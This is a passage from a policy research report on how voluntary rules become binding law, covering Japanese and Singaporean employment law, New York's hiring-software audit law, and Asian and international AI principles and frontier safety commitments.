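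Nishimura (2016) disputes the main result, finding no effect on older people's employment after allowing for unobserved differences between workers, and suggests that companies may have used legal methods to avoid the cost. The objection is serious because men born in different years may differ in ways a survey does not record. However, Kondo and Shigeoka's two groups had similar employment patterns until just before 60 and diverged at the age where the new duty applied. A general difference between generations would not obviously appear at that particular age. The obligation probably kept more men in work, though in worse jobs than they had held before.

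### Effort duties that stayed as they were

In 2021 Japan added another duty to endeavour, this time for companies to offer people work until 70. The Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ, 2025) describes it as "not legally enforceable". Companies can satisfy it by paying former employees as freelancers or letting them join a charitable project, though hardly any have done either. Asia Business Daily's *Starting Next Month, 'Obligation to Make Employment Efforts Until Age 70'* reported that year that the government planned to make the duty compulsory in the long term.

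This allows a comparison of the two kinds of duty among the same employers. Japan's labour ministry collected reports from 237,739 companies with at least 21 employees in June 2025. Of these, 99.9 per cent had the required arrangements for employment up to 65, while 34.8 per cent had arrangements up to 70, up from 25.6 per cent in 2021. Keeping a 69-year-old is a greater burden on an employer than keeping a 64-year-old, and the duty covering employment up to 70 is newer, so the gap overstates the effect of legal force.

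Older evidence from the 1985 equal opportunity law points the same way. The law also told employers to endeavour to rehire women who had left to have children. Wakisaka reports that fewer than 10 per cent of workplaces had a scheme for this up to 1985. The share reached 17 per cent by 1988 and then stayed at around 20 per cent through the 1990s. A minority of employers seem to act on a duty to endeavour fairly quickly, after which few willing employers remain.

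The binding duty to employ people until 65 carries no fine. Officials advise a company that breaks it, then issue a recommendation, and can publicise the company's failure to follow that recommendation. Companies report to the ministry each year, and it is easy to tell whether a company has an arrangement for keeping staff until 65. Workers can also sue. In 2016 a court awarded damages to a Toyota employee over the terms on which the company had offered to rehire him.

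Companies also followed the arrangement in practice. In the last ten months before the exemption ended, 29,630 people reached the age at which some companies could still refuse to keep them. The companies kept 92.1 per cent of them. Another 1.3 per cent wanted to stay but were turned away, and most of the rest chose to leave.

### Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act

Singapore had no general law against discrimination at work, but under the Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices, companies were asked to judge people on merit and not on personal characteristics. Pocock, writing for a human-resources vendor, describes the guidelines as non-binding but notes that the Ministry of Manpower could restrict the work passes of companies that ignored them. The same leverage made administrative guidance effective in Japan. However, a company that hired only citizens had no work passes to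 lose, and restricting passes did not compensate the applicants a company had rejected.

Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong announced in August 2021 that the government would write the guidelines into law. Parliament passed the legislation in two parts, in January and November 2025. The protected characteristics include age, nationality, sex, marital status, pregnancy, caregiving responsibilities, race, religion, language, disability and mental health conditions, according to Mothership's *New workplace fairness bill sets out procedures for workers in S'pore* (2025). The Act applies to decisions on hiring, appraisal, training, promotion and dismissal. The list is more precise than the principle of merit but also narrower, so an employer can violate that principle without breaking the law by rejecting someone for a personal reason that is not listed.

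The remedies are the largest change. A worker can bring a civil claim for the new "statutory tort of discrimination", although the law encourages both sides to settle first (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Rahmat Lim's law firm summary, *Workplace Fairness (Dispute Resolution) Bill passed in Parliament*, lists the state's powers as directions to employers, administrative fines and civil penalties. An employer who ignores a direction without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, according to Global Law Experts, and an official can ask a court to impose a penalty for serious breaches, such as dismissing someone who reported discrimination. The government will set the size of the administrative fines in subsidiary legislation.

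The manpower minister told Parliament that companies must also set up formal grievance procedures and may not retaliate against people who use them, according to People Matters' *Singapore’s Workplace Fairness Act to ban retaliation against whistleblowers*. Such a procedure is easy to inspect, but inspecting it reveals little about who gets promoted. Public judgments may help more. Hearings will be private, but the minister agreed that access to the judgments would help employers and workers.

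Companies with fewer than 25 employees are exempt. The government will review this exemption five years after the law starts, according to BritCham's *Parliament passes second Workplace Fairness Bill, paving way for roll-out in end-2027*. In April 2026, *Are You Ready for the Workplace Fairness Act?* (2026), from Singapore's fair employment body, TAL, confirmed that the Act takes effect at the end of 2027, so the review is due around the end of 2032. In the terms used earlier for AI provisions, the outcome is split because the duty is much stronger for larger companies and the listed characteristics, but workers at small companies gain no right to sue under it. Nobody can yet measure the effect on hiring.

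### Nine years on the board

Singapore's rule on company directors hardened much faster once it began to change. Independent directors are supposed to supervise a company's managers without being close to them, but their independence becomes less credible the longer they serve. The country's corporate governance code asked boards to review "particularly rigorously" the independence of anyone who had served for more than nine years. Companies could comply or explain why they had not, and the law firm Linklaters notes that many kept such directors and still called them independent. Directors who had served for more than nine years made up 24.6 per cent of independent directors in 2020, according to The Business Times (2023).

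From January 2022 a mandatory listing rule replaced the code's provision. A director could remain independent after nine years only by winning two votes, one among all shareholders and one that excluded the directors, the chief executive and their associates. Companies used this option heavily, although the exchange's regulator had warned them not to. Rahmat Lim cites a study by Victor Yeo, a business professor, of 391 seats held by long-serving directors due for re-election. Companies put 70 per cent of these seats to the double vote, along with 73 per cent of another 172 seats that were not yet due.

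According to the Singapore Exchange (SGX), it deleted the voting rule and set a fixed limit of nine years on 11 January 2023. It gave companies a transition period to replace the 462 directors affected. Because this is a listing rule and not a statute, the exchange could change it without a new Act. The fixed limit also removed a board's option under the code to make an honest case for a particular director, evidently because the regulator had seen too few such cases.

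### From employment law to AI

These four cases are a poor guide to how often voluntary rules become binding, because they were chosen for having done so. The duty to offer work until 70 has not become binding yet, and Japan's encouragement of extra measures to promote women, introduced in 1997, was still optional thirteen years later. Only 28.1 per cent of companies with at least 30 employees were taking such measures in 2010, according to Yamada. A search that started from voluntary rules instead of statutes would presumably find many that took a long time to become binding or never did. The cases are better evidence of what employers do once a rule is binding.

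These earlier rules also governed things that hardly changed while legislators deliberated. A promotion in 1997 was much the same as one in 1985, so parliament could observe employers for twelve years and then ban the practices it had seen. The rules on older workers took sixteen years to move from a duty of effort to an obligation. AI developers may replace their products several times before a legislature finishes one round of amendments, so a duty based on ten years of observed practice could apply to systems that nobody uses any more. The directors' rule shows that a body with its own rulebook can close a loophole within about a year. A ministry that can amend a decree or notice under an AI statute has a similar advantage in speed.

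The two Japanese laws differ in how easily officials can check compliance. Officials can check whether a 61-year-old still has a job, but it is much harder to find out why a company promoted one person over another. The obligation to keep employing older workers seems to have worked quickly, while many companies found ways around the ban on discrimination. If AI rules follow the same pattern, requirements to label generated images should work better than duties to assess risk or provide human oversight, where inspectors mainly see documents that the company wrote. But companies can comply with an easily checked rule and still weaken its effect. Japanese companies kept workers on after 60 at low pay, and an AI company could label every image in tiny grey letters.

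Negative compliance probably has a parallel in AI too. A Japanese company could avoid the equality law by outsourcing clerical work, and Mun expects companies in a global economy to avoid other laws by moving the affected work abroad. An AI developer facing strict duties for one use of its system could withdraw that use from the country, or describe the product so it falls outside the regulated category. The regulator would record no breach, and people in that country would either lose the service or use it without the protection the law was meant to provide.

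## How legal duties turn into paperwork, and when they change conduct

American employers faced a broad equality law about twenty years before Japanese companies set up their two career tracks. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Companies responded with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, none of which the Act explicitly required. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what became of these measures over several decades. She developed a theory of legal endogeneity, in which the organisations a law regulates gradually come to decide what it means.

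### How a company policy becomes a legal defence

The process starts when a statute does not make clear what an employer must do, and the employer asks a personnel manager or a lawyer. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, summarises Edelman's finding that these professionals, who worked for the company, tended to treat the Civil Rights Act as a risk of being sued. They came to focus on keeping the employer out of court, which is easier than making a workplace equal.

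They then created things a judge could see, such as written policies, complaint procedures and training courses. Some of these probably helped. But a company could also appoint a diversity officer with no authority, or set up a review board that rejected every complaint.

The new structures spread because professionals in different companies copied each other. More and more employers were giving non-union staff formal protections against unfair treatment, although neither the government nor a union had directly demanded them. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, attributed this to the legal climate. Once many companies had a grievance procedure, employees took their complaints there first, and the people who had designed the procedure decided what counted as discrimination.

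Finally, courts began to accept the structures as evidence. In 1986 the Supreme Court said that merely having a grievance procedure was not enough to protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a well-designed one could help. In 1998 it created a formal defence for employers who could show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure. Lower courts were often less demanding than the Supreme Court, and every case an employer won this way gave others a reason to write a similar policy.

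### Evidence from the federal courts

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the last step in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions issued between 1965 and 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how the judge in each opinion treated 45 kinds of structure, from harassment policies to redundancy plans. They recorded "deference" when a judge used a structure as evidence that an employer had not discriminated without examining whether the structure worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not.

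*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes an extreme example. A company's harassment policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and it did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the company, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

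Trial courts deferred in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35 per cent by 1999. Appeal courts in the sample never deferred before 1980, but by the mid-1990s they did so in almost 30 per cent of opinions. Estimates by Krieger and colleagues imply that each structure a judge accepted unexamined cut an employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, nearly as large an effect as when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate. Judges accepted almost twice as many structures unexamined as they examined and approved.

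A judge who has already decided for the employer might mention its policies only to make the opinion look more thorough. Krieger and colleagues had only the written opinions, so they could not rule this out. However, the association held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. A more serious limit is that the coders could not record whether each employer had discriminated, and some employers presumably deserved to win. The study is therefore good evidence that judges often did not ask whether a policy worked, but it cannot show how many employers won as a result despite having discriminated.

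### Privacy law and the company's own risk

Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy officers, lawyers and compliance vendors, and attended the conferences and online seminars where they learn how to handle new rules. Much of his article concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018 and requires companies to assess the impact of any data processing that poses a high risk to people's rights.

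The assessment is supposed to cover risks to the people whose data the company holds, but Waldman found that practical guidebooks and training courses often focused on the company's risk of being fined. One lawyer told him that many of the programmes he had seen concentrated on lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity. If the purpose of an assessment is to protect the company, the company mainly needs one it can show a regulator, and it matters less whether anyone changes the product after reading it.

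Precise rules do not necessarily solve this. Some privacy rules are clear but require only a procedure, and vendors sell software that can generate the records automatically. A rule can therefore be highly precise, in Abbott and colleagues' sense, and still leave a company free to treat its customers' data much as before.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more favorable conclusion after interviewing chief privacy officers at large companies, who described the law as a minimum and themselves as stewards of their customers' data. Waldman accepts that many such people exist, but he found that engineers, who build the products, often had a narrower idea of privacy and made decisions about it as they went along. Both accounts can be true, especially since Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose officers known as leaders in the field. Interviews can show how people think about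 a law, but they are a poor way to measure what happens to the data.

On his TeachPrivacy blog, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove agrees with many of Waldman's criticisms but still considers many privacy programmes "generally a good thing". Waldman notes that the GDPR's maximum fine, 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, does a lot to get executives interested. He also thinks courts and regulators have not yet accepted symbols of compliance with privacy law to the extent they have in employment law, so legislators could still stop them from doing so.

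### New York's law on hiring software

The closest test of these ideas in AI regulation comes from New York City. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. These duties, backed by fines of up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, make the law quite strong on paper.

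The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law also doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

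Auditors also have a good deal of freedom. The city's rules specify what they must report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Employers largely decide whether the law covers them. It applies only to a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same software to rank applicants, and only one would need an audit because the other claims to give interviews equal weight, which applicants have no way to check.

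About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent). Surveys suggest that hiring software is common, so these numbers look very low. But Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. Some may never have used such a tool, decided that theirs fell outside the definition, sent notices by email, or posted the audit where the students could not find it. They call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or is exempt.

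An employer may also have good financial reasons not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for failing to comply at 547,500 dollars a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might give lawyers the evidence to start one. In the audits the researchers found, 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Perhaps most of the software was fair, but the results may also look good partly because employers with worse ones had reason not to post them.

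Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants, often with some automation. Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and they calculate that tools could often fall below 0.8 depending on what the missing data would have shown. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old report with the new one, so their websites didn't show whether a tool had improved.

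In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling the city's enforcement of the law in its first two years "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but when auditors rang its helpline to make some, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the responsible department. Staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

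The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had already published an audit, so the department's review did not cover employers that had posted nothing.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. Such evidence is hard to get without looking for violations. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller's auditors concluded that it had the power and rarely used it.

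In August 2026 City & State (2026) reported on a separate audit in which the comptroller examined AI tools used by New York's own agencies. The comptroller criticised the city for relying on voluntary risk assessments and on agencies to report their own systems.

The employers Edelman studied responded to the Civil Rights Act by producing a great deal of paperwork, while most employers in New York produced none that the public could find. A company that can classify itself as outside a law does not need to produce paperwork to appear compliant.

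### Random safety inspections in California

The best evidence that enforcement can change what companies do comes from workplace safety. Inspections are normally hard to study because inspectors have good reason to choose dangerous workplaces, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones could make inspections look useless or even harmful. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even statistical adjustments for such differences can produce very inaccurate results.

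California's safety agency, however, selected some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for a random inspection but did not receive one. Because chance decided which workplaces were inspected, later differences between the groups probably resulted from the inspections.

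The inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries, and the cost of compensating injured workers was 26 per cent lower. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the companies' ability to stay in business. Any serious damage to the companies should have appeared in at least one of these figures, though inspections may still have cost them something.

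Both groups were subject to the same safety rules and penalties, so the study measured what an inspector's visit added to a law already in force. It may understate the value of inspections, since a company that was not inspected could still have improved its safety in case it was next.

The result only partly applies to AI. A safety inspector can see a missing guard on a saw, and the manager can replace it the same week. An inspector who wants to know whether a lending model treats applicants fairly needs data and considerable technical skill, and may not find a problem that is easy to fix. Visits also need to have consequences, which they seldom had in Nakagawa's account of Japanese inspectors.

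### Targets and reports that changed behaviour

Some paperwork does change conduct, even in the field Edelman studied. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly on American employers' efforts to promote women and members of minorities. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little, and some may have done harm. But companies increased their numbers of women and minority managers when they signed compliance agreements with the federal agency that oversees government contractors. These agreements set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion, and the agency could hold companies accountable for meeting them.

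A training programme and an agreement of this kind both produce documents, but the agreement specified a result, and an outside body could check the company's progress towards it. However, companies that sign such agreements want to keep government contracts, so this is partly the same leverage that made administrative guidance work.

Japan required employers to keep older workers on until 65, and this probably did keep more men in work. The duty also specified a result that officials could check from yearly reports. The reports can't account for all of the rise in employment among these men, because the duty itself required employers to offer the jobs. But the labour ministry, unlike New York's department, knew which companies to ask and what to ask them.

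### Predictions for AI law

Five features make a legal duty more likely to produce paperwork or silence. Each leads to a testable prediction about the Asian laws.

| Feature of the duty | Prediction | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The standard is vague | Companies adopt similar policies from law firms and consultants, and their products stay much the same | Companies redesign or withdraw systems because of the duty |
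| The company decides whether the duty applies | Few companies declare that they are covered | Declarations roughly match the known use of AI in the regulated fields |
| Nobody outside the company checks its work | Nearly all assessments report acceptable results | Companies' own assessments regularly identify serious faults, and they fix them |
| Results remain private | Mistakes survive until a regulator happens to find them | Regulators find and correct mistakes without outside help |
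| Inspections are rare | Companies file documents but do little else | Companies change their conduct before anyone inspects them |

A legal duty is more likely to change conduct when it sets a measurable result, an official list or threshold determines who is covered, and someone independent can test the product. It also helps if the public can see the findings and if companies expect an inspection that could have consequences for them. Requiring a result probably matters as much as any of the five features in the table. New York required employers to measure bias but not to reduce it, so an employer could have complied fully without changing a single hiring decision.

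A weakness in one of these features can undermine the others. Local Law 144 required independent audits and public reports, which should have made it effective, but an employer that classified itself as exempt avoided both. Self-classification therefore deserves particular attention in South Korea and Vietnam, where companies first judge for themselves whether a system is high-impact or high-risk.

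The seven AI provisions should also differ in how well they work, even within the same statute. Japan's employment laws and the features above both suggest that labelling will work better than risk assessment or human oversight. Incident reporting falls somewhere in between, because an outsider may notice a serious accident, but companies will usually decide whether a smaller failure counts as an incident. For frontier models, a computing threshold leaves less room for argument about who is covered, although developers still measure their own computing use.

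If inspection matters more than legal form, soft law such as Singapore's AI guidelines for banks should eventually change more behaviour than a statutory duty that no official checks. This prediction would be wrong if banks merely added an AI chapter to their risk manuals while companies under an unenforced statute changed their products.

The first figures under any new law will probably show more paperwork than changed conduct, because a company can write a policy in a week but may need a year to rebuild a product. During a grace period, it also risks little by waiting. The number of policies written or officers appointed would therefore be a poor test of whether the law has changed conduct. Better measures would be how many systems companies have declared, how often inspectors disagree with those declarations, and what companies changed after an inspector found a fault.

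## Voluntary AI principles and safety commitments, 2017 to 2024

In July 2017 Japan's communications ministry published draft guidelines for AI research and development, with nine principles for developers. Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, calls this approach "state-induced self-regulation", because the government wrote the rules and developers could choose to adopt them. The draft avoided questions of law and liability. Unlike the administrative guidance of earlier decades, it addressed every developer at once, and officials had no permits or loans to withhold from those who ignored it.

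Between 2017 and 2024, all four governments published voluntary AI principles. The texts contain mostly the same values but differ much more in how prescriptive they are for companies.

### Japan's principles and business guidelines

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which Japan's Cabinet Office issued in March 2019, were mostly about Japanese society. The text, which Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* reproduces in English, calls for an "AI-Ready Society" and for redesigning the country's social systems, industrial structures and governance. Its seven principles cover human-centred AI, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness together with accountability and transparency. They don't specify what a developer should test before releasing a product.

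The AI Guidelines for Business, published on 19 April 2024, were much more practical. The communications ministry and the economy ministry, METI, merged and updated the 2017 research guidelines, a 2019 text on using AI, and 2022 guidance on governance inside companies to produce them, according to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). The ministries have since revised them. An unofficial glossary, *AI Business Operator Guidelines*, lists ten principles, which add safety to the 2019 themes and treat fairness, transparency and accountability separately.

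The guidelines also divide responsibilities among three kinds of company. An outline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications distinguishes among developers, which prepare data and train models, providers, which build the models into products or services, and business users. If a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, the developer should look for bias in the training data, the provider should explain what the software can and can't do, and the retailer should use it only as the provider intended and tell applicants about it. A later statute that binds only one of these companies leaves the other two covered only by the guidelines.

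On most of the seven provisions, the Japanese guidelines recommend sensible measures but let each company decide how far to take them. They recommend that companies tell people when AI is in use, assess risks, involve human judgement where appropriate and check that their systems work. For the most advanced systems, the guidelines refer developers to an international code that Japan had negotiated a few months earlier.

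### Singapore's framework and test kit

Singapore's government focused on procedure from the start. The central bank issued principles for financial firms in 2018. The data protection commission, the PDPC, released the first edition of a Model AI Governance Framework on 23 January 2019 and a second a year later, according to PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). The framework is voluntary and has two guiding principles: companies should make automated decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and their systems should be human-centric.

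The rest reads more like a management manual. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) condenses it into four areas: governance inside the company, the level of human involvement, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. The advice on human involvement is the most distinctive. A company considers how likely its system is to harm someone, and how badly, then decides whether a person should make each decision, supervise the system and take over when necessary, or stay out of the process. For example, an online shop can reasonably let software recommend groceries by itself, but a hospital should have a doctor make the diagnosis.

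The company carries out this assessment itself, and nobody checks it. That was a problem even in New York, where the law required audits of hiring software. But Singapore's framework gives a well-meaning company a method, which Japan's 2019 principles did not. The PDPC also published a self-assessment guide and a collection of company examples with the second edition, according to its *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020).

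In 2022 Singapore added AI Verify, a set of software tests and questions that companies can use to check their own systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. The toolkit produces a report but sets no pass mark. A company that finds its software rejects older applicants more often can therefore keep using the software and choose whether to publish the finding.

A framework for generative AI followed in May 2024, covering nine areas. Three of them had received little attention in the earlier framework: incident reporting, external testing, and content provenance, meaning technical marks that show where a picture or recording came from. The earlier framework was mostly about software that makes decisions, but by May 2024 image generators and chatbots were in common use.

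### South Korea's and Vietnam's texts

South Korea's science ministry published national AI ethics standards in December 2020. They contain three principles (human dignity, the common good, and technology that serves its proper purpose) and ten requirements. Two of the requirements are fairly concrete. Companies should tell users in advance that a product uses AI and what risks it carries, and should try to give users a way to control a system that has clearly gone wrong. The standards contain no procedures for testing or accidents.

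Vietnam was the last of the four countries to issue general AI guidance. On 11 June 2024 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Decision 1290, which took effect immediately, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam*. The attached guide only recommends that developers follow it voluntarily, although the word "decision" sounds binding. The ministry's *Hướng dẫn một số nguyên tắc về nghiên cứu, phát triển* (2024) describes non-binding guidance as a provisional choice for the current stage, which was a reasonable warning that a law might follow.

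The guide's nine principles cover the same subjects as Japan's 2017 draft, in the same order, from cooperation and transparency to user support and accountability. Much of the detail matches too. The main local addition is a list of Vietnamese values, including patriotism, solidarity and self-reliance, that AI systems should not violate.

Parts of the guide are more specific than the South Korean standards. Under the guide, developers should assess risks to safety, security and privacy in advance, for example by testing a system in a laboratory or another protected environment. They should monitor the system in use and prepare ways to respond if it goes wrong, such as shutting it down or disconnecting it from the network. The guide allows either people or "other trustworthy AI systems" to take these measures, so it does not strictly require human oversight. Developers should also pay attention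 to explaining systems that can affect someone's life, body, privacy or property.

The guide has no advice on labelling AI output, although chatbots had been popular for a year and a half when it was published. This is probably because it was modelled on a Japanese document from 2017, when almost everyone could tell a generated photograph from a real one without a label. The guide also does not ask developers to report accidents to the authorities.

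### The OECD principles and the ASEAN guide

The texts resemble each other partly because governments drew on the same international list of principles. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes Japan and South Korea, adopted five principles for AI. They concern shared benefits, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The transparency principle covers explanation and redress, since it includes giving people harmed by an AI system's output enough information to challenge it.

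Singapore's first framework and Japan's Social Principles were both finished before the OECD adopted its list, so the four countries did not simply copy the OECD. Japan had written its 2017 draft to influence international talks of this kind, and the OECD list included Japanese ideas, now approved by several dozen governments. Later texts could draw on that list directly.

In February 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members include Singapore and Vietnam, published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics. *Singapore*, an unofficial website about the country, describes Singapore's framework as the guide's starting point, and the guide uses the same four areas. Smaller governments could recommend the guide to companies instead of writing their own. Vietnam's ministry nevertheless followed the older Japanese text four months later, so ASEAN membership evidently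 did not determine which model a country used.

### The Hiroshima code

The national texts mostly applied to any AI system, whatever its use. Two international texts were written specifically for frontier developers, and both have strong ties to the region.

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and started talks on generative AI at the Hiroshima summit that May. On 30 October, the G7 leaders agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline and summary by an American advocacy group, lists the code's 11 voluntary actions, which include identifying risks, watching for weaknesses after release, publishing reports, sharing information, securing models and marking AI-generated content. The code also covers incidents and outside testing, but it does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

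Companies did not sign the code as a contract, and in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor it. The OECD tried out a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries before opening it to everyone in February 2025. Every year, participants describe their practices and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare companies, but they still have to take a company's word that it runs the tests it describes.

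### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at a summit they hosted in Seoul. The UK government listed 16 companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Samsung Electronics and Naver, South Korea's largest search company, also signed, as did the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies joined later, including two from China, MiniMax and 01.AI. No company from Japan, Singapore or Vietnam signed. (The United Arab Emirates supplied two signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.)

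*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Signatories would assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and state in advance what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

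For example, one threshold in Anthropic's policy is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes this threshold. Anthropic has to test for this ability, and a model that has it needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. Under the Seoul promise, the company should not release the model if that protection is inadequate.

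On paper, this is the most demanding of the voluntary texts, because a company that stops work on a model could lose its market position. However, each company writes its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. In Abbott and colleagues' terms for legalisation, the promise creates no legal obligation and gives no outsider the authority to apply it. Its precision depends entirely on the company, so even a careless developer could keep it.

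### Promises to the White House

The most detailed study of whether companies keep voluntary AI promises examines eight commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the original wording to split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

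The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because no company scored above two-thirds, and even if the other five had all scored that much, the average would be only about 21 per cent. Companies scored next lowest, at 34 per cent, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

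The highest average score was 92 per cent, for watermarking and provenance, but half the companies did not make audio or images and got the points automatically. The eight that did still averaged about 84 per cent, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them followed a shared industry standard. Labelling therefore looks like the easiest commitment to keep and to check.

A score of zero means that a company did not publish sufficient evidence, not necessarily that it broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish proof. Some also did little model development, so they had few weights to protect. But the scoring was lenient about vague commitments. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption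 on its services makes abuse harder to detect. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed how anyone behaved, and none of its 16 companies came from the four Asian countries.

### Frameworks without a firm promise to stop

The Seoul signatories had also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, all from signatories, including Naver. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that the other eight signatories had not kept the promise. They included Samsung and all three Chinese companies.

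Naver's framework covers only part of what the company promised in Seoul. METR found that it has conditions for halting a model's release but none for halting its development, and did not count it among the nine frameworks with capability thresholds. Naver does set out when it evaluates its models. South Korea's only other signatory had no framework on METR's list.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 documents against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. The grading was harsh because the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. It may be fairer to compare each company with other AI companies. One that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

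The wording of the frameworks is a bigger concern than the scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and often did not say who would decide. Several measured the danger of their models against what competitors had already released. If every company does this, each new release can lower the standard for the next. Stelling and colleagues assessed only documents, so a company may behave more or less responsibly than its framework suggests.

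By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Zhipu, which had renamed itself Z.ai, and the French signatory Mistral still needed to publish a full framework.

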